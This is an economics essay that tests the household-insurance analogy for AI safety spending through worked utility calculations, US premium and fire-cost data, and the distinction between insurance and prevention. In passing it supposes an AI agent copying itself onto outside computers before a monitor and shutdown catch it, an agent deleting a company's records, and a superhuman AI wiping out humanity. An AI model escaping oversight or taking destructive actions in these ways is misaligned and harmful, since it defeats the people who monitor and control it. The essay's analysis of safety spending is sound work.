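# Household insurance as a model for spending on AI safety

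## How household insurance works, and the argument from it to AI safety

With household insurance, a homeowner pays a company a yearly premium, and the company promises to pay for repairs or rebuilding if fire, wind or another listed cause damages the home. Most policyholders receive nothing in a given year, but few think they wasted the money. People who want governments and companies to spend more on AI safety often point to this. They argue that a family that insures a house it does not expect to burn already accepts the reasoning for spending money to guard against an AI disaster that nobody can show to be likely.

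In this argument, AI safety work means research, testing, monitoring and oversight meant to stop advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Examples include checking whether a model will help a user make a weapon and monitoring what AI agents do on a company's computers. The worst harm considered is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, told Gilson (2026) that extinction could happen in two ways. Someone might use AI to engineer a virus that kills everyone, or a superhuman AI might itself wipe out humanity, perhaps without malice, as a far more capable alien species might.

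### One policy, worked through

Take a household that owns $500,000 in all, of which $400,000 is the house. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance, one in a thousand, that it loses the house completely. Its expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by the probability:

$400,000 × 0.001 = $400 a year.

The fair premium is $400. Over a very long run, a household that paid it would spend as much on average as one without insurance.

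An insurer can carry this gamble more easily than the household because it holds many such gambles at once. Suppose 100,000 identical households buy the policy and their fires are unrelated. The insurer should expect about 100 total losses a year, and in roughly 19 years out of 20 the count will fall between 80 and 120, so claims will cost between $320 and $480 per household. With only 1,000 customers, it would expect one loss a year but have a 26% chance of two or more, and two would cost double what it had collected in fair premiums. Insurers call this combining of separate risks pooling. It works badly when many losses happen together, as in the Palisades and Eaton wildfires of January 2025, which caused insured losses of $41 billion, according to figures from the broker Aon that S&P Global (2026) cites. A catastrophe that struck everybody at once would be the extreme case. Insurers protect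 themselves by spreading their policies across regions and by buying their own insurance, called reinsurance.

An insurer has to charge more than the fair premium to pay its staff, agents and claims adjusters and make a profit. The part of the premium above the expected loss is called the loading. Because of the loading, customers lose money on average, so one might ask why a sensible household would buy insurance.

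The answer is risk aversion: people prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same expected loss, because money matters more to a poorer person. A household reduced to its last $100,000 would feel the loss of a further $1,000 much more than it does at $500,000. Economists often put numbers on this with logarithmic utility, which measures well-being by the natural logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of well-being. The most the household would pay, call it P, is the sum that leaves it exactly as well off with insurance as without:

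ln(500,000 − P) = 0.999 × ln(500,000) + 0.001 × ln(100,000)

Subtracting ln(500,000) from both sides gives

ln(1 − P/500,000) = −0.001 × ln(5)

P = 500,000 × (1 − 5^(−0.001)) ≈ $804.

The household would therefore pay up to about $804 to insure against a loss with an expected value of $400. Any premium between the two figures leaves both the household and the insurer better off, provided it covers the insurer's costs. The household would pay the extra $404 only because the loss is large relative to its wealth, as variations on this example show.

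| Loss | Yearly chance | Fair premium | Most the household would pay | Multiple of fair premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5% | $500 | $505 | 1.01 |
| $400,000 | 0.05% | $200 | $402 | 2.01 |
| $400,000 | 0.1% | $400 | $804 | 2.01 |
| $499,999 | 0.1% | $500 | $6,518 | 13.0 |

Halving the probability halves both the expected loss and the most the household would pay, so the multiple stays the same. For a loss of $10,000, the household would pay barely more than the fair premium, which is why financial advisers tell people not to insure small things. The loss in the last row would leave the household with one dollar, and it would pay thirteen times the expected loss to avoid that. If the loss left nothing, the household would pay any sum short of its entire $500,000 to avoid even the smallest chance of it, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

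The $804 also depends on the choice of utility curve. Economists sometimes assume a stronger dislike of poverty, with utility equal to minus one divided by wealth. On that assumption, the same household with the same house and fire risk would pay up to about $1,992. Anyone who cites "what a prudent household would pay" has assumed a degree of risk aversion and should state what it is.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else will bear the loss. Suppose that for $150 a year the household could maintain a sprinkler system that halved its chance of losing the house. That would cut its expected loss by $200, so an uninsured household ought to buy the system. A fully insured household paying a fixed premium would save no money by doing so. Insurers counter this with deductibles, which leave the first part of any loss with the customer, and with discounts for careful owners.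 GAO's *Homeowners Insurance* (2026), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, describes insurers that charge less for masonry houses, and an Alabama rule that requires insurers to cut the wind part of the premium for homes that meet a storm-resistant building standard.

### What American households pay

Real policies differ from the worked example in ways that matter to anyone who wants to use their numbers. Industry claims data for 2018 to 2022 show 0.24 fire and lightning claims a year for every 100 insured houses, or about one house in 417. The average payout on those claims was $83,991, according to a figure from the Insurance Information Institute, a trade body, cited in PropertyCasualty360's *Strategies for a hassle-free home insurance claim* (2024). The expected fire loss is therefore about $202 a year per house. That is half the fair premium in the worked example, so a 0.1%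 yearly chance of losing everything is on the high side if fire is the only danger. The average fire claim is also far smaller than the value of a house, because most fires damage only part of it, such as the kitchen.

Fire accounts for a modest part of the premium. Wind and hail claims are almost twelve times as common as fire claims and average about $13,500 each. In *Examining Homeowner Property Insurance Market Dynamics*, a study for the association of US state insurance regulators, Czajkowski and Harms (2026) counted 71.2 paid claims per 1,000 policies in 2024 from all causes, with an average claim of $13,349 in 2025 dollars. They put the average premium that year at $1,600, of which the $202 for fire is about an eighth. Much of the premium covers losses such as storm-damaged roofs and burst pipes, which are neither very unlikely nor ruinous, so saying "we all pay $1,600 a year in case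 the house burns down" overstates the sum several times over.

Sources disagree about the average premium. GAO gives $2,829 for 2024, while the regulators give $1,600. Czajkowski and Harms divided the premiums insurers wrote by the number of policies in force, whereas GAO used a commercial model that estimates each property's premium from insurers' filed rates, the building's replacement cost and its year of construction. Either method is defensible, but the numerator and denominator of a comparison should come from the same one.

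The loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, indicates the size of the loading. For US homeowners insurance it has varied widely, from 75.5% in 2023 to 65.2% in 2024, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and 53.7% in 2025, which S&P Global reports as the lowest since 2015. No hurricane made landfall in the United States in 2025. At those ratios, the worked household would pay premiums of about $530, $613 and $745 to cover its $400 of expected loss. All three are below $804, the most it should pay under logarithmic utility, so it should buy in each case. It would refuse only if the loss ratio fell below about 50%.

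A low loss ratio in one year does not mean that insurers routinely overcharge. Claims and expenses on US homeowners policies came to 110.5% of premiums in 2023 and 99.3% in 2024. GAO found that they exceeded premium income in 22 of the 30 years from 1995 to 2024, and that the underwriting loss averaged 4.2% over the whole period. Insurers make up the difference by investing premiums while they hold them. Most of the loading that households pay has gone toward the cost of running the insurance company.

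The Insurance Research Council's *Homeowners Insurance Affordability* (2025) puts average spending in 2022 at $1,559, or 2.09% of the median household income of $74,580. The share was 1.19% in 2001, and the Insurance Research Council (2025), in announcing those findings, projected a further rise to 2.4%. The share varies widely across the country. GAO's modelled premiums were highest relative to income in Florida, Louisiana and Oklahoma, on a scale whose top band starts above 10.6%. Risk explains part of the variation. Homes in areas of severe or extreme wind risk cost about 58% more to insure than similar homes one risk level down, around $1,294 a year.

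### The argument in premises

With those terms in place, the argument from the house to AI runs as follows.

1. An existential catastrophe caused by AI is unlikely, but it would be ruinous.
2. The yearly sum needed to guard against it is small beside what people stand to lose.
3. Prudent people pay small yearly sums against unlikely but ruinous losses, as they do when they insure their homes.
4. So society should pay for AI safety work.

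Because the opening premise includes the word "unlikely", the argument suits someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at perhaps one in a hundred or one in a thousand, but not someone who thinks catastrophe is probable. If the household's yearly chance of loss were 90%, the fair premium would be $360,000, and moving out would make more sense than buying insurance. Jones drew the same distinction in conversation with Gilson, saying that a person need not put the probability at 90% before wanting to act, and that even 1% justifies economically large actions.

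Huw Price, a philosopher who was academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, defends something close to this premise without mentioning insurance. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks today. Price replied that wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk does far more harm than wrongly worrying about one, so those who want to set the risk aside carry the heavier burden of proof. As a benchmark he used commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and called that rate a very crude upper bound on the risk people might accept from an AI that threatened the species. Price's rule is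 about when a risk deserves attention and doesn't help decide how much to spend on it, so a person could accept his whole argument and still think a few million dollars a year enough.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "small" in premise 2. The household's $804 is only 0.16% of its wealth because the chance of loss is small. At a 1% yearly chance of losing the house, the same calculation gives about $7,983, which most families would notice. Jones's figures for AI are also larger than talk of a modest premium suggests. He told Gilson that optimal US spending on reducing AI risk is at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. US homeowners paid $165.2 billion in premiums in 2024, according to Czajkowski and Harms. If Jones is right, the country should spend nearly twice as much on AI safety as it does on insuring its homes. The conclusion may still hold at that price,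 but a speaker can't then support it by pointing to how easily a household can pay its premium.

Premise 3 is true as a description of what people do, but it is weaker evidence of prudence than it seems. About 88% of US homeowners carry insurance, according to PropertyCasualty360. However, mortgage lenders require it, so many of those homeowners never made a free choice. About 5% of policyholders file a claim each year, and some of them surely value help with ordinary repairs more than protection against ruin. The calculation above supports the premise better, because it shows that paying would be reasonable whatever people actually do.

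The argument also changes who pays when it moves from households to society. A household that pays its premium gets its own cover, whatever its neighbours do. A company that spends on AI safety, or slows down, bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit, including competitors who carried on as before. Jones describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the choice that is best for each party leaves all of them worse off. Each laboratory reasons that the others will go ahead even if it slows down, and that it may be safer than they are, so it should stay in the race. He suggests taxing GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run, to fund safety research. The conclusion about society therefore involves a problem of collective payment that a household does not face.

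### Who makes the comparison

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, compared AI safety research to home insurance in the institute's mid-2010s introduction to the benefits and risks of AI. He wrote that people can support a modest investment in safety research without believing the risks are high, as long as they think the risks are not negligible, just as a non-negligible chance of fire justifies modest spending on home insurance. This careful version of the argument supports some spending but leaves the amount open.

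Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach the same conclusion through ordinary government cost-benefit analysis. The usual philosophical case for preventing catastrophes rests on longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh very heavily in present decisions. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley object that this case implies people now alive should reduce existential risk even if doing so requires extreme sacrifices, and that democratic governments cannot take this as a guide. They hold that the case for preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters does not need longtermism. The household comparison is similarly modest, since a family insures against its own loss, out of its own income, and stops when the premium would reduce its well-being by more than the cover is worth.

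The word "insurance" is also used for a different proposal, in which AI companies would have to pay for the danger they impose on everyone else. In the household comparison, the potential victims choose to pay the premium themselves. The online essay *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* discusses the proposal to charge companies, and one commenter objected that a company could avoid the payment by promising humanity a slightly larger share of the gains from superintelligence.

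Climate economists made the insurance comparison earlier. In 2006 the British government published the Stern Review, which called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. Economists argued fiercely about its low discount rate, the rate at which it marked down future losses relative to present ones. In a 2007 review of the report, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the debate should instead focus mainly on how much to spend on slowing global warming as insurance against a small chance of ruinous catastrophe. Two years later he showed that standard cost-benefit analysis gives no bounded answer under certain assumptions about how slowly the probability of extreme warming falls away. The cause is the same as in the last row of the table above, where the household is left with almost nothing. William Nordhaus, the best-known modeller of climate economics, replied that the result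 depends on special assumptions about probabilities and preferences and does not hold in general.

Gernot Wagner and Weitzman brought the idea to a wider public in *Climate Shock* (2015). They estimated a chance of about 10% that, on the path the world was then following, warming would eventually pass 6 degrees Celsius, and they presented climate policy as a way to manage that risk. The 10% is not directly comparable to the household's 0.1% chance of a fire, because the household's figure is per year and the climate figure covers a very long period. Spread evenly over a century, 10% comes to about 0.1% a year, the same as the household's figure. People often make the same mistake with AI by comparing a probability for the century, or for all time, with a yearly premium.

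Economists described cutting emissions as insurance, although it makes a hot planet less likely and does not compensate people for the damage, as household insurance does. People later used the word in the same loose way in the debate about AI.

### What carries over, and three difficulties

Two lessons from household insurance also apply to AI. It can be rational to pay more than the expected loss, and to do so every year, when the loss would take most of what one has. A critic who multiplies the probability of a loss by its cost and calls any larger payment irrational ignores risk aversion. For the household in the worked example, the critic's limit would be too low by a factor of two.

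The other lesson is that premiums are not wasted just because the house survives. At a yearly chance of 0.1%, about 95% of households will pay for fifty years, a total of $20,000 each at the fair premium, and never lose the house. When they paid, they could not know they would be in that group. By the same reasoning, a decade without an AI catastrophe would not show that safety spending had been foolish. This reasoning justifies only premiums of a sensible size, since a household that had paid $5,000 a year for the same cover would have overpaid whether or not its house burned down. The insured household also knows that its cover was real, because it holds a contract and has seen neighbours collect, but if no AI catastrophe comes, people will not know whether the safety work prevented one or whether none was ever coming.

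That uncertainty arises because insurance does not prevent losses. Insured houses burn as often as uninsured ones, or slightly more often if their owners grow careless. Spending on AI safety is meant to make a disaster less likely. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished these two kinds of spending in 1972, along with a third that makes losses smaller. GAO reports that Alabama has given about 10,000 homeowners grants to strengthen their roofs against storms, and that roofs built to the stronger standard had fewer and less severe insured losses in Hurricane Sally in 2020, despite facing higher winds on average. Those owners still buy insurance separately. AI safety work looks much more like strengthening a roof than buying insurance. The household would pay $804 for insurance because the policy removes the financial loss entirely, but it should pay about $80 for a device that only lowered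 the yearly chance of losing the house from 0.1% to 0.09%.

The insurance calculation assumes that money can make up for the loss. In the worked example, a $400,000 payout restores everything the household had except the photographs. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so the loss has to be valued some other way. Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, the roughly $10 million that US agencies use when they weigh safety rules.

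AI catastrophe also has no claims record, the past data insurers use to set prices. Czajkowski and Harms counted 7,354,437 paid claims on US homes in 2024 alone. Even with that much data, insurers' prices differ. GAO compared two insurers in California and found base rates for fire damage, excluding wildfires, of about $492 and $159, though each company adjusts its rate for the particular house, so the final premiums may be closer. For rare disasters, insurers have fewer claims to draw on, so they use computer models of storms and wildfires. They revise these models after bad years, as the industry did for California after the fires of 2017 and 2018, and sometimes leave a market where they cannot charge enough. Expert judgement is not a reliable substitute for data. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the Space Shuttle, while engineers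 whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the loss of *Challenger* put it at about one in 100 launches. Those engineers could at least draw on earlier flights, but there are no earlier AI catastrophes, so Jones had to supply the missing figures himself. He ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other unknowns. The best amount to spend averaged slightly above 8% of GDP and was zero in about a third of the runs.

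## Deciding whether safety work is insurance or prevention

A household can spend money on fire risk in the three ways that Ehrlich and Becker distinguished in 1972. Market insurance, like the policy in the worked example, only pays money after a loss. Loss reduction makes a loss smaller if it happens. For example, a sprinkler may keep a fire from spreading beyond the kitchen. Prevention makes a loss less likely, as when an electrician replaces old wiring.

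Ehrlich and Becker called loss reduction "self-insurance" and prevention "self-protection", and most economists still do. "Self-insurance" is confusing because in business a company that "self-insures" has only set money aside to cover its own losses. "Prevention" is ambiguous too, since *Prevention and Precaution*, by Courbage, Peter and colleagues, uses it for both reducing a loss and making it less likely. The distinction is worth keeping because, as Li and Peter (2018) point out in *Should We Do More When We Know Less?*, the two kinds of spending have little in common except that they lower the expected loss.

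### Sorting AI safety work

*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the same categories to what countries do for their security. Whether AI safety work counts as insurance or prevention can depend on which loss is meant, so the loss has to be specified first.

A sprinkler system is also hard to classify. It doesn't make fires rarer, but it keeps them small, so fewer of them destroy the house. The household in the worked example valued one because it halved the chance of losing the house. The sprinkler is prevention if only the destruction of the house counts as a loss, and loss reduction if every fire does.

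The loss from AI might be an ordinary accident, such as an agent deleting a company's records, or the existential catastrophe that the household insurance argument is about.

| Activity | Against an ordinary accident | Against an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend | Prevention | Prevention |
| Testing before release | Prevention, if someone acts on the results | Prevention, if someone acts on the results |
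| Monitoring and shutdown plans | Loss reduction | Prevention |
| Preparation for recovery, such as food stores and backup power | Loss reduction | Prevention of a permanent collapse, no help against extinction |
| Liability cover | Market insurance | Nothing |

Alignment research is the easiest to classify as prevention, because it addresses the cause of harm, as rewiring a house does. Testing is closer to paying an electrician to inspect the wiring. If the owner learns that the wiring is dangerous and doesn't fix it, a fire is as likely as before. Similarly, a company that finds its model can help someone make a weapon, and releases it unchanged, has learned of a risk without reducing it.

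Monitoring, like a sprinkler, can count as insurance or prevention, depending on which event you consider. Suppose an AI agent starts copying itself onto outside computers, a monitor raises the alarm, and staff cut the agent off ten minutes later. The monitor limited the damage from the copying, so it served as insurance. It also served as prevention if the copies would otherwise have led to a catastrophe.

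A shutdown plan can be neither insurance nor prevention. For example, an automatic cut-off might stop a dangerous system but also trip on false alarms, each time taking down the software of a hospital or a bank. Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, a survey of fifty years of work on the subject, excludes from the definition of self-protection any activity that raises the chance of small losses by more than it lowers the chance of large ones. The cut-off might still be a good idea, but its value depends on how bad the outages are compared with the disaster, and a calculation that includes only one loss can't compare them.

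Stores of food and seed, and power and communications that work without AI, most resemble loss reduction. They count as prevention only because the definition of existential catastrophe includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They make such a collapse less likely by letting survivors rebuild, but they would do nothing against an AI that killed everyone.

The remaining item on the list, liability cover, is the only one that is insurance in the ordinary sense. It pays the claims of people harmed by a company's AI. The policy insures the company against lawsuits, which gives potential victims a better chance of being paid. After human extinction, no one would be left to make a claim. Insurers may also require or fund precautions, but that is a separate service from paying claims.

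### What the household would pay for prevention

Whether safety work is insurance or prevention affects how much it is worth. Under logarithmic utility, a household with $500,000 would pay up to $804 to insure its $400,000 house against a 0.1% risk of fire. A sprinkler that halved the damage or new wiring that halved the chance of a fire would each reduce the expected loss by $200 a year. A risk-neutral household, which cares only about averages, would therefore pay up to $200 for either. The household with logarithmic utility would pay up to $549 for the sprinkler and $401 for the wiring. The sprinkler is worth more because all of its benefit comes in the year of the fire, when the household needs money most. If a fire breaks out despite the new wiring, the household is left with $100,000 minus the cost of the wiring.

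Li and Peter write the most a household would pay for prevention, v, as the sum that leaves it exactly as well off as before. With wealth W, loss L, a chance of loss p before the spending and q after it, and utility u, the condition is:

(1 − p) × u(W) + p × u(W − L) = (1 − q) × u(W − v) + q × u(W − L − v)

On the right-hand side v comes off wealth in both cases, whether or not the house burns. With natural logarithms and the household's figures, the equation for the wiring reduces to

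0.0005 × ln(5) = −0.9995 × ln(1 − v/500,000) − 0.0005 × ln(1 − v/100,000)

and v comes to about $401. That is twice the $200 saving, almost the same multiple as for insurance. The multiple holds up because a household that has paid for the wiring very seldom has a fire anyway.

Suppose instead that the house stands on a crumbling cliff, with a 90% chance of loss this year, and an engineer offers to bring the chance down to 80%. The expected loss falls by a tenth of $400,000, so a risk-neutral household would pay up to $40,000. For the household with logarithmic utility the equation becomes

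0.1 × ln(5) = −0.2 × ln(1 − v/500,000) − 0.8 × ln(1 − v/100,000)

and v is only about $17,490. Risk aversion doubled the value of halving a small risk, and here it has cut the value of a much bigger reduction by more than half.

The reason is that when prevention fails, the household loses the money it spent as well as the house. If it paid the engineer $40,000, then four times in five it would lose the house anyway and have $60,000 left instead of $100,000. One time in five it would keep the house and have $460,000. Under logarithmic utility, that gamble is as good as having about $90,200 for certain, while doing nothing is as good as having $117,500. Ehrlich and Becker had already noticed the source of the difference, in a remark Peter quotes, that unlike insurance, "self-protection does not redistribute income". An insurance policy moves money from the years without a fire to the year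 with one, whereas prevention takes the same sum out of both.

Changing the terms of payment confirms that this is the cause. Peter describes a variant, by Liqun Liu and colleagues, in which the customer pays only if things turn out well, as with a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings. If the household owed the engineer's fee only when the house survived, it would promise up to about $276,000. It would pay this fee one time in five, so its average payment would be about $55,300, which is more than the $40,000 a risk-neutral household would pay.

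Insurance doesn't have this problem, because a risk-averse household gains from full insurance at a fair price however likely the loss. At a 90% chance of loss, the fair premium is $360,000, which would leave the household with $140,000 whatever happened. Doing nothing is worth only $117,500 to the household, so it would pay a premium of up to $382,500.

The table shows how much the household would pay to cut its chance of loss by one percentage point, starting from different levels. A risk-neutral household would pay $4,000 at every level.

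| Chance of loss before and after | Most the household would pay under logarithmic utility |
|---|---|
| 1% to 0% | $7,983 |
| 10% to 9% | $5,835 |
| 25% to 24% | $4,048 |
| 50% to 49% | $2,687 |
| 90% to 89% | $1,750 |

The two households would pay the same amount for prevention when the chance of loss is about 25%. Risk aversion increases what a household would pay when the chance is lower and reduces it when the chance is higher. The first row matches the price of full insurance against a 1% risk because removing a danger entirely makes a household as safe as insuring fully against it.

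For AI, the result gives people who think catastrophe is unlikely a stronger case for safety work. Someone who puts the yearly chance at one in a thousand can argue that safety work, like an insurance policy, is worth more than the expected loss it removes. The argument doesn't work for someone who puts the chance at 90% and is considering a measure that would lower it to 80%, at least if people would survive the loss and miss the money. The reversal disappears when the loss is death, because the dead can't use money they saved.

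Buying insurance also changes the value of prevention. With full cover at a fair premium, the household on the cliff would pay up to $40,000 for the engineer's work instead of $17,490, because the work would cut its premium by $40,000. But with the 0.1% risk, cover lowers the value of the new wiring from $401 to $200. Li and Peter credit Ehrlich and Becker with showing that insurance is a substitute for loss reduction but can either replace prevention or encourage it. This all assumes that the insurer lowers the premium when the risk falls, so that moral hazard doesn't arise.

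### Why cautious people may buy less prevention

The household's figures illustrate a result that surprised economists when Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) proved it in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*. If two people differ only in how much they dislike risk, the more risk-averse one always spends more on loss reduction but may spend less on prevention. Bruno Jullien, Bernard Salanié and François Salanié showed in 1999 that greater risk aversion raises spending on prevention only if the probability of loss is small enough. How small depends on the tastes of both people being compared, so, as Peter notes, it is far from obvious how to test the result with data.

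Much of the explanation is prudence, which in economics means saving more when the future becomes more uncertain. Mathematically, the third derivative of a prudent person's utility function is positive, as it is for logarithmic utility. Eeckhoudt and Gollier (2005), in *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention*, concluded that prudence tends to discourage prevention. A prudent person wants money in hand for a bad year, and paying for prevention leaves less of it.

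Peter gives an example in which prudence alone determines the choice. Someone with $200 faces a 65% chance of losing $100 and can pay $30 to reduce the chance to 35%. The expected loss falls by $30, the same as the price, so the average outcome stays at $135. The variance, the usual measure of spread, also stays the same. But the worst outcome falls from $100 to $70, and every prudent person declines the offer. Under logarithmic utility, refusing is as good as having $127.50 for certain, and accepting is as good as $124.60. A person who disliked risk but had no prudence would be indifferent. For the household with the $400,000 house, removing prudence while keeping risk aversion would move the turning point from about 25% to 50%.

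Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Prudence and Prevention*, Mayrhofer and Schmitz combined measures of people's attitudes to risk with records of their health care, treating flu vaccination as prevention and mammograms as loss reduction. Among people at high risk, such as those over 60, prudence had a significant negative effect on vaccination. This is only one setting, and people have many reasons to skip a flu jab.

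All of these results put the payment and the danger in the same period, but AI safety research comes years before the harm it is meant to stop. Menegatti (2009), in *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model*, found that when people pay first and face the risk later, prudence favours prevention, because the payment no longer makes them poorer in the period when the loss may strike. That would support using the household comparison at high probabilities, but it assumes that people can't save. Hofmann and Peter, in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, let people save as well and got the earlier result again, that a more risk-averse person buys more prevention only when the probability of loss is small enough. This is because money spent on wiring this year leaves less in the bank next year. Countries can save and borrow, so the version with saving is probably the better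 guide for them, and the warning about high probabilities still applies.

Safety work may not succeed, and Li and Peter studied how uncertainty about a precaution's effectiveness changes its value. Uncertainty lowers the value of loss reduction. The household would pay $549 for a sprinkler certain to halve the damage, but only $401 for one equally likely to prevent all of the damage or none of it. Uncertainty does not change the value of prevention as long as the average reduction in probability stays the same. An electrician who is equally likely to have removed nearly all of the chance of a fire or hardly any of it is worth as much as one who has certainly halved it.

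A sceptic who gives alignment research a one-in-four chance of working should therefore count a quarter of its full effect, with no further deduction for uncertainty. This holds for someone who treats an unknown probability as if it were equal to its average. Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, and according to Peter's survey, theorists have found that this preference raises spending on prevention under some conditions and lowers it under others.

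The size of a safety budget is therefore poor evidence of how frightened its owner is. G. H. Sweeney and T. Randolph Beard proved in 1992 that, for any two people, there is some precaution on which the first would spend more and another on which the second would. A government that spends little on AI safety may think the danger is small, think the available measures are ineffective, or be saving its money for the aftermath.

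### What a country spends on fire

Most of what households pay for fire safety isn't a separate item in their budgets, because it is included in the price of the house and the toaster and in local taxes. Zhuang, Payyappalli and colleagues (2017) tried to add it all up in *Total Cost of Fire in the United States*, a report for the research arm of the National Fire Protection Association, which writes fire codes. Excluding wildfires and vehicle fires, they estimated that in 2014 Americans spent $273.1 billion on protection and insurance and lost $55.4 billion to fire.

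| United States, 2014 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Fire departments, including donations and volunteers' time | 90.1 |
| Fire safety in new buildings | 57.4 |
| Making products to fire-safety standards | 54.0 |
| Maintenance, works fire brigades and training | 36.5 |
| Fire retardants, disaster planning and standards | 11.5 |
| Fire insurance premiums minus claims | 23.6 |
| Loss: deaths and injuries | 40.4 |
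| Loss: property | 13.2 |
| Loss: business interruption and other indirect costs | 1.9 |

The insurance figure counts only what insurers kept after paying claims, because the table already includes claims as losses. The researchers assumed claims were a fraction of the $15.1 billion in property and indirect losses, so total fire premiums were at most about $38.7 billion. Spending on preventing and fighting fires was $249.5 billion, at least six times as much. Homeowners' total premiums would be the wrong comparison, since only a modest part of them covers fire.

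Some of the $249.5 billion is questionable. Five items, totaling $102 billion, are projections from a single estimate made in the early 1990s, and Zhuang and colleagues give them their worst score for uncertainty. The $46.9 billion for volunteers is what it would cost to replace them with paid staff, which nobody pays. The figure for fire departments' own spending is probably too high as well, since the researchers assigned 95% of that spending to fire when 64% of calls were for medical help. But without the projections and the volunteers, about $100 billion remains, which is still nearly twice the losses and well over twice the highest possible total for premiums.

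The table doesn't separate prevention from loss reduction, and probably nobody could. Fire departments mostly make fires smaller. Standards for electrical goods mostly make fires rarer, though they also keep a burning appliance from fueling the fire. Fire-resistant walls don't prevent fires from starting, but they make a building much more likely to survive one.

In 2014 dollars, spending rose from $113.5 billion in 1980 to $273.1 billion in 2014, while losses fell from $105.0 billion to $55.4 billion. Zhuang and colleagues give fire protection much of the credit but say they can't calculate how much. Other changes, such as the decline of smoking, must have helped. They also report that the total cost of fire fell from 7.6% of GDP to 1.9%, but the 7.6% appears to come from dividing 1980 costs in 2014 dollars by 1980 GDP in 1980 dollars. With that corrected, the 1980 share would be a little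 over 2.6%, and the fall much smaller.

Newer figures cover fewer items but support the same conclusion. US governments spent $80.3 billion on fire services in 2024, up from $51.6 billion in 2014, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government current expenditures*. NFPA's *Fire Loss in the United States During 2024* (2026) reports that fires caused $19.1 billion in damage and 3,920 deaths that year. Valuing each death at the $10 million that US agencies use for a statistical life brings the loss to about $58 billion, before injuries, which is less than the cost of government fire services alone, though those services also answer medical calls.

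A large protection bill next to a small loss could mean that the protection works or that the country overpays for it, and the totals don't show which. They do show that insurance is a minor part of what people pay because of fire. AI safety work corresponds to the larger part, which is protection. The closest household expense is an owner's share of the electrician's bill in a block of flats, where one bad connection can burn the homes of people who had no say in it. Residents of such blocks are bound by a building code rather than each owner's preferences, and they pay taxes for a fire brigade.

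That comparison makes it harder to call the sum modest. The $249.5 billion was about 1.4% of GDP, in the same range as the 1% or more that Jones told Gilson the United States should spend on reducing AI risk. For a speaker who wants a small, familiar number, the fair comparison is the cost of rewiring one house, and the owner can ask the electrician which fires the work will prevent.

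## Valuing a loss that no payout can repair

A $400,000 payout would rebuild the household's home but wouldn't bring back the family photographs. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, asked how much cover a sensible person would buy for something irreplaceable. Their examples also include good health and the life of a spouse or child. They found that a risk-averse person will usually buy less than full cover, even at a fair premium, and may buy none.

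### Why people leave irreplaceable things uninsured

At a fair premium, a household should keep buying cover until an extra dollar would do as much good after the loss as before it. A fire that destroys the house leaves the household poor, so an extra dollar would do much more good than before, and the household buys full cover. A household that loses only its family photographs is sadder but no poorer. An extra dollar would do about as much good as before, so the household gains nothing by insuring the photographs.

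Suppose the household with $500,000 would pay a thief $20,000 to get its photographs back. If owning them adds the same amount to its well-being however rich it is, then under logarithmic utility it should not insure them. But it would pay about $20 to lower the chance of losing them by one in a thousand, so it should buy a fireproof box instead. Anyone who judged the value of the photographs from the household's insurance policy would wrongly conclude that they were worthless.

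Death is the extreme case, because money is useless to a dead person. Someone with nobody to provide for therefore has no reason to buy life insurance. Such a person would do better with the opposite contract, an annuity, which pays people for as long as they live, and they give up their money when they die. *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (Breyer and Felder, 2002) describes a fair version in which survivors share the money put in by those who die. A person with a 1% chance of dying this year who put in $500,000 would have about $505,000 if alive at the end of the year and nothing if dead.

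People buy life insurance to provide for their survivors. In one case that Cook and Graham describe, a household insures each member for that person's net financial contribution plus the cost of a funeral. A parent who brings home $80,000 a year and spends $30,000 of it on their own needs would need cover for the other $50,000 a year, for as long as the family depends on it. By the same rule, the demand for insurance on a young child is negative, because the child costs more than it brings in. Most parents would still give up nearly everything they own to save the child.

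Human extinction would leave no spouse or children to collect a payout, so providing for them is no reason to insure against it. A policy against extinction would be worthless to the buyer, and the seller would keep the premiums without ever paying a claim. The value of avoiding extinction has to be based on what people would pay to stay alive.

### What people would pay for a lower risk of death

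Take a person with no heirs, whose chance of dying is p. Let w be the person's wealth, u(w) the well-being that wealth gives while alive, and D the well-being assigned to being dead, which doesn't depend on money. Someone offers to lower the chance of death by a small amount d. The most the person would pay, m, leaves them exactly as well off as before:

(1 − p) × u(w) + p × D = (1 − p + d) × u(w − m) + (p − d) × D

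If m is small, paying it lowers well-being by about m × u′(w), where u′(w) is the value of one more dollar. Substituting u(w) − m × u′(w) for u(w − m), and ignoring the tiny product of d and m, gives

m ≈ d × [u(w) − D] / [(1 − p) × u′(w)]

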